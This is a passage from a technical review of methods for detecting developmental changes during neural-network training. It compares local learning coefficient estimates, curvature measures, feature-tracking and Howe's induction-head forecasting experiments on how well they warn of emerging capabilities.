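These matches are encouraging but don't amount to a blind test. The team drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes, and a search could easily find one in a stage thousands of steps long. A stricter check would place boundaries at random, or by the slope of a metric that takes less compute to log, and count how many behavioural changes line up just as well. The stages do recur across runs, since the LLC gave LM1 to LM4 and all five regression stages with each of five random seeds. LM5 split further in three of the five language runs, but the estimates were noisy that late in training.

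The regression model's third and fourth stages give the best evidence that the measurement adds to the loss curve. Over 280,000 steps the LLC fell by 56, while the loss fell by only 0.12, which a developer would probably read as slow refinement. Meanwhile the model was losing its ability to learn from sequences with unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer were going to zero. The loss could not reveal the decline because it averages over typical inputs, and the model was still improving on those. A test on large inputs or a log of the weights in each layer would have revealed it easily, but only if somebody had thought to run the test or read the log.

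Hoogland and colleagues make this argument themselves. A specific metric can easily isolate a stage once researchers know that the stage exists and roughly what it contains. The LLC requires no such knowledge, so it can reveal a change that nobody was looking for, but it doesn't identify what changed.

The same study uses another method that requires no such knowledge and takes less compute. At each checkpoint, the team recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. They reduced the path of these outputs over training to its three main directions, then looked for sharp turns and places where the path circled a fixed point. In the language model, these marks fell at steps 7,000 and 17,700, near the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. In the regression model, the team matched marks at 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100 with the boundaries at 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000. A fourth mark, at 168,900,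 fell in the middle of LR4.

The paper presents the path of the outputs as corroboration for the LLC, but it is also a competing method, since it takes only forward passes and no sampler. It roughly located three of the six boundaries that the loss curve does not clearly show. In this study, then, only the LLC located the other three, at steps 900 and 8,500 in the language model and 320,000 in the regression model.

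Sampling across all the language model's checkpoints initially took about 200 GPU-hours. For repeat runs, the team used fewer chains, which took about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU processors and were still enough to identify the first four stages.

### The LLC against the Hessian

The trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is closely related to the Fisher trace, but it depends on the model's error on the data and not only on its predictions. Hoogland and colleagues tracked this trace and the Hessian's largest eigenvalues as the regression model trained. These statistics missed three of the four LLC boundaries. Curvature began falling at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began rising again at about step 120,000, while the LLC was still falling.

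So the two measures are not interchangeable, at least in this model. But the comparison scores the Hessian by how many of the LLC's boundaries it reproduces, which unfairly assumes that those boundaries are correct. The Hessian's turn at step 20,000 might mark a real change that the LLC missed. To find out, someone would have to score both measures against the behavioural changes.

The loss is a single number for the whole model, so it cannot show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated a separate LLC for each attention head of a small language model and found that heads with similar functions had similar LLC curves over training. The Hessian trace can also be computed for each head. In their comparison, it gave related information about development, but less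 clearly. This is a modest advantage for the LLC, and a tuned version of the trace might narrow it.

The same comparison can be made for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. The training loss gives no warning of the improvement because it is close to zero throughout the wait. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that in small networks learning modular addition, LLC estimates made from the training data alone follow the onset of generalisation and vary with how severe the grokking is under different training settings. The estimates are clearly more useful here than the training loss, but not obviously more useful than the loss on held-out data, which also follows the onset and takes only a single forward pass to compute.

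The same work gives a theoretical reason to prefer the LLC to the Hessian. Curvature can change when the network's behaviour does not. In the earlier two-parameter model with loss ½(1 − ab)², every setting with ab = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. The Hessian trace there is a² + b², so it is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, while the LLC is 1/2 at both settings.

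The estimate loses this property when τr² is low. At 0.1, the quadratic formula gives about 0.08 at the first setting and 0.45 at the second. A developer gets the theoretical advantage only at settings where the estimate counts directions.

### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues supplied the independent standard that the earlier comparisons lacked. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts closing brackets in strings such as "( [ ] )", at all 154 of its public checkpoints. Using only interventions and no geometry, they identified 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feedforward blocks) as a circuit. Some components encode the current token, others track which brackets are open, and later ones read off the required type and turn it into a prediction. When the team removed the 24 dimensions that represent the open brackets, accuracy on new strings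 fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random sets of 24 dimensions left it at around 60%.

The team then measured the Fisher trace and causal effect of every component at every checkpoint. The causal effect is how much the model's predictions changed when the team set the component's output to zero. They used a partial rank correlation to test whether the two measures rise and fall together after allowing for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation is 1 if the two always follow the same order after this adjustment, and 0 if they are unrelated.

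For changes from one checkpoint to the next, the median correlation across components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them. So curvature contains information about causal change that the loss and the weight norm don't. For levels, the raw correlation dropped from 0.59 to 0.15 after the same adjustments, so the loss and the weight norm accounted for most of that agreement.

However, most of the 0.51 correlation isn't specific to individual components. When the team paired each component's Fisher trace with the typical causal effect across the whole model, the correlation was 0.50, almost the same as with the component's own effect. With the effect of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. The Fisher trace is thus fairly good at showing when the model as a whole is changing, but poor at showing which components are changing. One reason is that a component's curvature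 also depends on other layers. When the team broke down the changes in curvature, only 21% came from the component's own weights, and the rest came from the layers that feed it and the layers that receive its output.

Two other quantities were specific to a component. The first is the "gain Fisher", which measures how sharply the predictions respond when someone slightly scales a component's output. Its changes matched the changes in the component's causal effect almost perfectly (0.97), but matched the model-wide pattern only weakly (0.12). The close match is partly expected, since scaling an output down by a few per cent is a milder version of setting it to zero. But the gain Fisher takes only a few forward passes to compute, and the ordinary Fisher trace added almost nothing once the team had allowed for it.

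The second is the count of constrained directions, the quantity closest to what the LLC is meant to be. The team calculated it from the curvatures at τr² = 1,000,000. Changes in the count correlated at 0.40 with the component's own effect and at 0.13 with the model-wide pattern. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09. Their influence grew mainly because they acted more strongly along directions that the data had already constrained. This doesn't change the count, so an alarm based on it would have been weakest where a known mechanism was growing.

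### What remains beyond curvature

Ji and colleagues also measured how much the fourth-power part of the loss, which curvature does not capture, contributed to the estimate while the model's predictions stayed intact. The median contribution was 0.032% at τr² = 10,000. In a separate test at the final checkpoint, with a carefully controlled sampler, the LLC estimate ranked the 144 components in almost the same order as the Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. At those settings, a developer could compute the trace instead of sampling.

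Interactions between components were the exception. For 43 pairs within the circuit, the team measured how much changing one component altered the network's response to the other, over and above curvature. This measure correlated weakly with the difference between the damage from removing both components and the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The median correlation was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

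The standard sampler gives quite different estimates, but mostly because it moves the weights so far that the predictions change. The team ran 48 chains with commonly used settings, and none ended with the predictions intact. The estimate was negative for at least 21 of the 24 combinations of component and checkpoint they tried.

With weaker localisation, the LLC estimate can become the loss curve turned upside down. This happens when the samples damage the model so badly that their average loss is about the same at every checkpoint. The formula subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from that average, so only the checkpoint's loss changes the estimate. In the team's main sweep, the loss at the final checkpoint was 1.38 nats and the average over the samples was 10.56, barely better than guessing at random from the vocabulary. Across all the checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation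 of about 0.99 with the negative of the loss. The resemblance was weaker after the first 2,000 steps, so much of it came from the steep early fall in loss.

This can't explain all the stages in the small transformers. During LM3, LR3 and LR4 the loss and the LLC both fell, and an upside-down loss curve would have risen. But it could explain LM4, when induction heads formed. The revised version of the study implies nβ of about 21.7. If the first version used the same value and the average loss over the samples stayed constant, the 0.40 fall in loss would have raised the LLC by 8.7, and the recorded rise was 8.6. This may be a coincidence, since the same calculation gives 51 for LM1, where the recorded rise was 26. Plotting the average loss over the samples next to the LLC would reveal the problem in any future study.

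The wide-ranging sampler did detect one thing that the signals that take less compute missed. As Pythia-1B learned the task, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) got better at estimating the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. Ji's team checked which signals tracked this improvement. The values are median correlations across components, except for the loss, which is a single series.

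| Signal | Whole of training | Steady trend removed | Change between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampler's estimate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fisher trace of the model's predictions | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Gradient size | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Effect of removing the component | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Loss | −0.37 | 0.11 | −0.12 |

The sampler's figure is by far the highest in the middle column. But the inverse of the weight norm, which takes almost no computation, does nearly as well. It reached 0.51 after similar adjustments, and adjusting for it as well reduced the sampler's figure to 0.46. A monitor has to detect when something changes, so it depends on the last column, where every signal is close to zero. The sampler's estimate followed the slow growth of this feature over training but did not show at which checkpoints it grew.

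### Which kinds of information are new

The evidence best supports using the LLC to discover changes in small models. It divided training at points where the average loss showed no sign of a change, without anyone specifying what to look for. In the regression model, it also moved as the model became less robust in a way the training objective could not measure. Output trajectories may provide some of the same benefit with less compute, and comparing the two methods directly on new runs would take little compute.

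The evidence that the LLC estimate adds anything to curvature is mixed. In the small regression model, the two measures behaved differently. In Pythia-1B, they were almost the same at settings that left the model's predictions intact, and the gain Fisher would have been better for identifying which component was changing. But that study covers one model and one artificial task. Even at the final checkpoint, the correlation between the LLC estimate and causal effect fell from 0.64 to 0.16 when the team switched from artificial strings to brackets in natural text. Neither result settles what would happen with another capability.

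None of these comparisons tested whether a signal comes before the change it would warn of. The stage study matched boundaries to changes in the same period, and Pythia-1B learned its brackets gradually and only in part, so there was no clear point that a signal could precede. For now, a developer with limited compute should probably log the loss on many slices of data, the weight norms and the gain Fisher of each component, and run the sampler only when those logs are flat.

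## Showing that the internal change comes before the behaviour

An internal measurement can warn of a capability only if it changes before the capability appears. A single training run is weak evidence of this, because either could change first by chance, so the order has to hold across runs with different random seeds. The test of behaviour also has to be sensitive enough to detect the capability while it is still weak, or the internal change will seem to come first only because the test missed the capability's early stages. Finally, the structure being measured has to help produce the behaviour, because coming first is not enough to make a measurement a warning. The number of training steps, for example, rises before every capability appears but doesn't help predict any of them.

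Researchers usually test whether a structure causes a behaviour by ablating the structure, or removing it, and checking whether the behaviour gets worse. Ablating a finished model shows only that the finished model needs the structure, so suppressing the structure during training is more informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Scores on a grammar benchmark rose after the models had formed attention heads that follow grammatical relations, and suppressing this attention pattern delayed the rise. This is good evidence that the structure came first and contributed to the improvement. However, the heads formed during a sharp drop in the training loss, so someone watching only the loss curve would have had a warning at the same time.

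### How a harsh score creates a false lead

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer that is scored as correct only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. It then gets about 11% of answers right when p is 0.80, and about 60% when p is 0.95.

Suppose per-token accuracy, p, rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over 10,000 training steps, and an internal measure rises in exact proportion to it. The internal measure is halfway up at step 5,000, when the model gets only 6% of answers fully right. That share doesn't reach 50% until about step 8,660. On a chart, the internal measure seems to lead behaviour by more than 3,600 steps, even though per-token accuracy, which is also behaviour, rose at the same time as the internal measure.

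Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised the general objection in 2023, mainly about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth improvement. The argument applies equally to checkpoints of a single model.

The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the correct choice and a continuous measure of error. Both measures began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a threshold, as accuracy did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models that were learning addition by the worst loss on any token of the answer, a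 continuous counterpart to requiring every token to be correct. The results from different random seeds still fell into separate clusters.

Even a real jump in behaviour doesn't show that anything inside the model changed earlier. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures jumped at the same time, which is evidence against the jump being a scoring artefact but gives no lead time. To test a claimed lead, researchers should rescore the behaviour with a continuous measure at the same checkpoints and see how much of the lead remains.

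Researchers also need to keep the same test questions throughout. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained models with 30 million parameters to follow chains of relations between entities, then fitted probes on questions that a model did not yet answer correctly. With questions in coded symbols, the probe picked the right answer from 40 options in 10.2% of held-out cases, compared with 4.6% for an untrained model. With English-like questions, the probe was right in only 5.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for guessing from the frequency of the answers. Lam-Muir did not test whether the models used this information.

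Lam-Muir had planned to track the probe's accuracy over training, but the design made this impossible. Questions left the sample once the model learned them, so the probe was tested on a different set at each checkpoint. Only about 55% of questions stayed in the sample from one checkpoint to the next, and no two consecutive checkpoints shared enough questions for the analysis. A rise in accuracy could have meant that the model was developing the answers internally, or that the remaining questions were easier to probe.

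### Hidden progress in grokking and parities

The best-known example of an internal change that comes before the behaviour is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They found that the trained network turns each number into rotations around a circle at five frequencies, combines the rotations, and reads off the sum. Removing any of these frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing almost everything else lowered it by 70%.

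The team then used two measures to look back over the network's training. For the "restricted loss", they kept only the five frequencies, to see how well the new circuit worked alone. For the "excluded loss", they removed only those frequencies and tested the network on its training data, to see how well it did by memorising.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
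| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore started forming about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped, and the team found similar phases in other small models. The choice of metric doesn't explain this delay, because test loss is continuous and still stayed flat while the circuit formed. On new data, the memorised solution was evidently outweighing the circuit's correct answers. The test loss dropped when weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the parameters, removed the memorised solution.

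Nobody could have used this lead during the run, because calculating both losses requires the five frequencies, which the team took from the finished network. The team also tracked two quantities that don't require them. The concentration of the weights on a few frequencies, whichever those were, rose sharply only in the last phase, when the test loss was already dropping. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, so it was the early sign available at the time. But developers already log this sum, and they can't tell from its fall that a network is about to learn addition. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the change will happen.

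For a different problem, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) proved that progress can be almost invisible in behaviour. In a sparse parity task, a network receives a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and has to give the product of k of them without being told which k matter. Guessing most of the right positions doesn't help, because the product of any other set of positions has zero correlation with the answer. In experiments, loss and accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then improved suddenly, while the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily. Measuring that change doesn't require knowing the right positions, so a developer could track it during training. The measure also distinguished these runs from runs on pure noise, a control that most work on early signals lacks.

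The team's simplest network shows why the progress is hidden. It multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs, and one input in each group matters. Take three groups of 100 inputs, with every weight starting at 1. The weights on the irrelevant inputs don't change, while each relevant weight w grows at the rate w², so that

w = 1/(1 − t).

Early on, the 99 irrelevant inputs in each group swamp the relevant one. Working out the accuracy from these weights gives:

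| Training time, t | Relevant weight, w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

Halfway through, the relevant weight has doubled, but accuracy is barely above chance. Barak and colleagues prove that as the groups grow, the network's error is at least 49% for almost all of the time before it succeeds.

Even so, the length of the lead depends on the size of the test. The team checked accuracy on 8,192 strings, which gives a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points, so 50.2% would be indistinguishable from guessing. On a million strings, the sampling error is about 0.05 points, and the same accuracy would be clearly better than guessing. So part of the lead in this example comes from using a test of ordinary size. Larger groups make the effect on behaviour smaller, and a test large enough to detect it soon becomes impractical.

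Both results concern small networks learning a single artificial task. According to Barez and colleagues, studies have not shown that the quantitative conclusions about grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training.

### When features appear in pre-training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied when readable features form in language models, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that splits the activations from all the checkpoints into one shared list of features and gives each feature a strength at every checkpoint. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. More complex features tended to peak later, and previous-token features came before induction features. Some features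 formed abruptly and others gradually. Two more copies of the smaller model, trained from different random seeds, followed the same broad pattern.

The team then tested what the features do. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb after a phrase like "The teachers near the desk". Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted the choice at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only those features restored it. Randomly chosen features had far less effect. In a harder task, the model had to work out which of two people received something. Removing the top features hurt its performance, but keeping only those features wasn't enough to restore it.

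These ablations show that the features contribute to the behaviour at the checkpoints where the team removed them. They don't show that the features formed first, since removing a feature that formed at the same time as the behaviour could have the same effect. Late in training, the checkpoints were also almost 14,000 steps apart, so they couldn't reveal a shorter gap between a feature forming and the behaviour appearing.

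The method also uses information from later in training, because the crosscoder calculates how active a feature is by adding up activations from all 32 checkpoints. It also sometimes splits one concept into several features that exist at different times. Ge and colleagues found this for long passages of repeated text, where one feature disappeared abruptly and a near-copy replaced it. Larger crosscoders split the concept into more features. A monitor that counted new features would report transitions here even though the network had the concept all along.

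The same problem makes *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) hard to interpret. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and ran it on earlier ones, using exam questions as input. Fewer than 3% of the autoencoder's concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active by the end of training. The checkpoint analysis includes no ablations, and no exam scores to compare with the steps at which concepts became active.

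A concept may also have existed earlier in a form that the final autoencoder could not detect. Ge's team found that most features changed direction drastically around step 1,000 and then kept rotating slowly. In Pythia-12B, the share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the representations may have been reorganising, which seems more likely than the model losing that many concepts and quickly relearning them.

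Internal changes can come before or after a change in behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's knowledge improved rapidly. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), by contrast, features continued to develop from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract ones after accuracy had levelled off. A warning based on those later changes would have come after the model had gained the capability.

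### A live signal with an eight-epoch lead

A signal that developers could compute during training, without labels or a finished network, would avoid the problem of hindsight. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes one. It comes from fitting a simple model of clusters to a network's internal representations as they develop. The model has a precision β, which is higher when the clusters are tighter. Below a critical value, the clusters all sit on top of each other at the centre of the data. Above it, this arrangement is unstable and they start to separate. The critical value is

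β_c = 1/(largest variance of the representations in any direction),

so if the largest variance is 4, the clusters can separate once β exceeds 0.25. The warning signal is the ratio β/β_c.

Yang tested it on an image network trained without labels for 50 epochs. One run was healthy and four had altered training settings. Two of the altered runs collapsed from the start. In the other two, the signal had diverged from the healthy run's by epoch 2, about eight epochs before there was a clear difference in cluster accuracy, which measures how well the network's groupings match the true image classes.

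Yang used only one random seed for each condition, so it isn't clear whether the lead would recur. Yang also chose the thresholds for a "difference" afterwards, at half a log unit for the signal and 5% for cluster accuracy. A lower accuracy threshold could have shortened the lead, so the metric objection still applies to this result.

The two runs also ended very differently. Cluster accuracy was 25% in the run without a safeguard against collapse and 70% in the run with smaller batches, compared with about 55% in the healthy run. An alarm at Yang's threshold would have gone off at epoch 2 in both runs, without indicating whether the coming change was good or bad.

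The "lottery" in the title concerns the features of sparse autoencoders, which Yang trained on a frozen language model. After 5% of training, Yang ranked the features by purity, meaning how consistently each responded to one part of speech. By the end, the top tenth had an average purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth 0.47. The result held across three seeds. The early ranking predicts how readable the autoencoder's features will be, but not what the language model will be able to do.

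Yang's grokking experiments had three seeds per condition and showed a much longer lead. In the standard setting, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the network generalised at about step 8,900. The ratio passed 1 first in every run that generalised. But it also passed 1 at about step 36 in all three runs without weight decay, and none of those had generalised after 50,000 steps. The ratio ended higher in those runs than in the ones that generalised.

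Yang argues that the ratio and the strength of weight decay together predict whether a network will grok and roughly when. In these experiments, nearly all of the predictive power came from weight decay, which a developer chooses before training starts. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 lengthened the wait before grokking from 8,900 steps to about 147,000, while the crossing stayed at nearly the same step. If Yang had included only successful runs, the crossing would have looked like a perfectly reliable early warning.

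## Forecasting a capability in advance: the induction-head experiments

Researchers need negative runs, in which the capability never appears, to measure how often a warning signal gives false alarms. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, built such runs deliberately. Each alarm had to include a forecast of the range of training steps in which the model would learn to continue repeated text. Howe measured how often the forecasts were right, how early they came, and how often alarms went off in runs where the ability could not develop. This is probably the most complete test of a training-time warning so far, though it covers one well-understood capability in small models.

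### The circuit and the runs

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explained in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that a previous-token head supplies the record that an induction head searches, so Howe used the previous-token head as the precursor. At each evaluation, Howe scored every first-layer head by how strongly it attended to the previous token, and an alarm went off when the highest score reached 0.10.

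Howe measured the capability itself by giving the model random sequences that repeat and recording how much the repetition improved its predictions. Induction counts as having emerged when this "copy advantage" is at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. At 2 nats, the model gives the right token about 7.4 times the probability it would without the repetition. Howe had earlier used half of each run's own maximum as the threshold, but outliers late in training made that rule fail twice. That rule also can't be used during a live run, because the maximum isn't known until the run ends.

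Copy advantage is a continuous measure, so the lead is less likely to come from a score that ignores partial progress. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a model's accuracy on repeated tokens rose slightly later than the attention scores of its induction heads. The average rank of the correct token, which registers partial progress, changed at about the same time as the attention scores. Howe's models also got slightly better at copying before they reached the 2-nat threshold, so a more sensitive test would have given an earlier sign. But the timing of this early improvement did not predict when a run would reach the threshold (the correlation was −0.03).

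Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which the next token depends on the current one and some passages repeat. A trial run of the first design showed Howe that models could copy by counting back a fixed number of positions, which requires no induction head, so the final design varies the distance between repeats. Thirty of the models had two layers and differed only in their random seeds. The other 15 could not develop induction. Ten of them trained on the same language without repetition, so copying brought no benefit, and five had only one layer, too few for the circuit.

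The method monitors one known circuit, and it can't detect a circuit that nobody has described yet. It uses neither the LLC nor susceptibilities. It only requires running the model on test sequences and reading its attention patterns, which takes much less compute than sampling, and Howe ran the whole project on a single consumer graphics card. The results therefore support the general idea that internal changes can come before a capability, but they don't show that the tools of developmental interpretability would detect those changes.

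### Whether the precursor has to come first

An induction head needs the previous-token head's output, but the previous-token head doesn't have to form long before the rest of the circuit. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer models to label an image by finding a matching one earlier in the sequence. To study the circuit's parts separately, they fixed part of the computation in its finished form from the first step of some runs, so that the model had to learn only the rest.

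With a perfect previous-token attention pattern supplied, the sudden drop in loss looked much the same. Supplying the whole output of the first layer shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000, but it was still sudden. The network also had to develop a part that matches the current token to the earlier record and a part that copies the label to the output. The previous-token head is therefore only one of three parts whose progress determines when induction appears.

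In some models, previous-token attention comes last. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer that has to recall which label went with which item. They proved that the copying part emerges first, then the matching part, then previous-token attention. This can happen because an untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over everything before the current position, so it already retrieves a little of the right token. That weak signal is enough to train the later parts, which then strongly push the first layer to sharpen its attention. In this model, an alarm on previous-token attention would go off just as the capability arrived. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied a two-layer model with some of its weights frozen and also found that later parts of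 the circuit were learning before earlier ones.

Both models are simpler than the ones developers train, and Howe's low threshold may detect a previous-token head well before it is fully formed. Still, these results mean researchers have to measure the order for each kind of model and data rather than deduce it from how the finished circuit works.

### Forecasts for individual runs

Induction emerged in all 30 of Howe's unblocked runs, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm preceded induction in every run, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms tended to develop induction earlier. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.911 to 0.995.

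To make the training loss as strong a baseline as possible, Howe tried many thresholds and kept the one that worked best in hindsight. The step at which the loss fell below 2.077 had the same rank correlation with emergence as the precursor, 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps after the event, so in effect the loss detected the change as it happened. Howe had committed in advance to comparing the two signals by rank correlation alone, and by that criterion the precursor failed to beat the loss. Howe reports this failure and now requires every signal to be scored on both correlation and lead.

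Another baseline is to forecast from past runs alone. Someone who had trained these 30 models could predict, before the next run started, that induction would probably emerge between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's alarm narrows that 1,750-step range to about 300 steps, but only about 1,000 steps before induction emerges. For a developer who mainly wants time to prepare, the wide early forecast might be more useful. Howe had required the slowest run to take at least 1.3 times as long as the fastest, so that there would be some variation to explain, and the actual ratio was 1.31.

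Howe turned each alarm into a range using split-conformal calibration, which sets the width of a forecast from its past errors. The point forecast is the alarm step plus 975. Howe computed its errors on 15 of the runs, then chose a margin around the forecast that should contain the true step 90% of the time. With 15 errors, the standard recipe for this target uses the largest one. The resulting ranges had a median width of 300 steps and contained the true step in all 15 remaining runs. An equally narrow range built around the loss threshold also contained the true step, but with only 50 steps to spare.

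### Blind tests and public models

Howe already had all 30 results when choosing this calibration, so the stronger evidence comes from later runs. Before starting them, Howe published the full rule in a public code repository. The rule was to raise an alarm at a score of 0.10 and forecast that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps later. The first blind test used wider models and rarer repetition. Induction emerged within the forecast range in all 10 runs, and Howe had set the pass mark at 7. The second test used a new language of the same kind, and the forecast was right in 9 of 10 runs. Each test also included three blocked runs, none of which set off an alarm. The repository is Howe's own rather than a third party's, but its time stamps are public.

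Howe tested whether the same order holds outside these artificial languages by examining checkpoints of five public Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the previous-token score was 0.37, while the copy advantage was 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage had risen to 9.7 nats. The precursor gave an earlier alarm than the best-case loss threshold in four of the five models. However, the loss did better here than Howe had predicted, giving about one checkpoint of real warning.

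Two models from another family, OLMo, showed the same order. At 8 billion tokens, the first had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copy advantage of 0.71 nats, and the copy advantage passed 2 nats by 12 billion tokens. At 1 billion tokens, the second had a previous-token score of 0.22 and no copy advantage. Howe next measured the second model at 21 billion tokens and found the capability, so the lead could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 20 billion tokens.

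These checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual runs. All five Pythia models were trained with the same batch size and context length, and all five developed induction between the same two checkpoints. Predicting "about 2 billion tokens" every time, without using the precursor, would have worked just as well.

The order in which induction heads and previous-token heads form also depends on the criterion for formation. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found three strong induction heads in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model at 23 billion tokens, but the model did not have 30 clear previous-token heads until 117 billion. This doesn't contradict Howe, because induction needs only one or a few previous-token heads and Howe's alarm responds to the strongest. But a monitor that counted previous-token heads could have gone off long after the capability appeared.

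Xu also found an earlier internal change in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The output of one future induction head spread over many more directions between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and the head was first clearly performing induction at 6.3 billion. The lead was at most about twelvefold, because Xu had no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens and the head may have started performing induction in that gap. If this model changed at about the same point as Howe's smaller Pythia models, the lead was closer to fourfold. Xu chose the head because it ended up performing induction, and the same measure also rises in heads that develop other functions.

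A monitor also can't follow the same few heads throughout training. In the three models Xu studied, only about a third of the heads that were induction heads either when the ability first appeared or at the end of training were induction heads at both points. In one model, the two strongest early heads later stopped doing induction almost completely, and other heads took over. Howe's rule avoids this problem by taking the highest score in the layer, whichever head it belongs to.

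### False alarms when the precursor has another use

Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even in the ten runs without repetition, and to cause false alarms there. They didn't form, because the next token in the language depended only on the current one, so looking further back helped a model only when passages repeated. The lack of false alarms was therefore partly due to an unusually simple language.

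Howe then designed a language to defeat the rule. Each token in this language depends partly on the one before it, so a previous-token head is useful whether or not anything repeats. Howe correctly predicted that the alarm would fail. It went off in all 10 runs where induction could not develop, at steps ranging from 650 to 4,400.

Natural text is more like this second language. The word after "of" is easier to guess when the word before "of" is "cup" than when it is "king". Previous-token heads therefore help a model predict real text, and it may develop them even if induction never follows. In the Pythia and OLMo models, these heads came first, but induction emerged in every model, so these models provide no evidence about false alarms.

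Howe fixed this by requiring two signs at the same evaluation, the previous-token score and a small improvement in copying. Neither was reliable alone, since the copying sign also gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. Together they gave none in the 10 blocked runs of the difficult language or the 10 runs without repetition in the original language. Across all of Howe's language experiments, the combined alarm never went off in the 33 blocked runs, though that is a small number for estimating how often a rare error occurs. In the 10 unblocked runs of the difficult language, the alarms came in exactly the same order as the emergence times, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

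This is a good result, but the alarm now works only once the model has started to copy slightly, so it no longer comes before every change in behaviour. It predicts when a weak ability will become strong. That could be enough for copying text, but for a dangerous capability, a developer would have to know what the first weak signs look like and have a test sensitive enough to find them.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

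The forecast of 825 to 1,125 steps held in the first two blind tests, so Howe tried to find out what determined the delay. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. At the lower learning rate, a delay of 975 steps would become about 2,200, more than 1,000 steps past the end of the forecast range. The rule had passed both tests because neither changed the overall speed of learning very much.

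Howe then looked back at 80 runs from all the experiments and found that the alarm came at a fairly constant proportion of the time to emergence. The median was 84.3%, and the runs ranged from 73.9% to 89.8%. The best single forecast of the emergence step is therefore about 1.19 times the alarm step (1/0.843). For the forecast range, Howe used multipliers from 1.11 to 1.36, which cover all 80 runs.

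If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the forecast runs from step 6,105 (1.11 × 5,500) to step 7,480 (1.36 × 5,500), with a best guess of about 6,545. The table compares this forecast with the others a developer could make.

| Basis of the forecast | Steps in which induction should emerge | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay after the alarm | 6,325–6,625 | 300 |
| Proportion of the time elapsed | 6,105–7,480 | 1,375 |
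| The 30 earlier runs, without an alarm | 5,650–7,400 | 1,750 |

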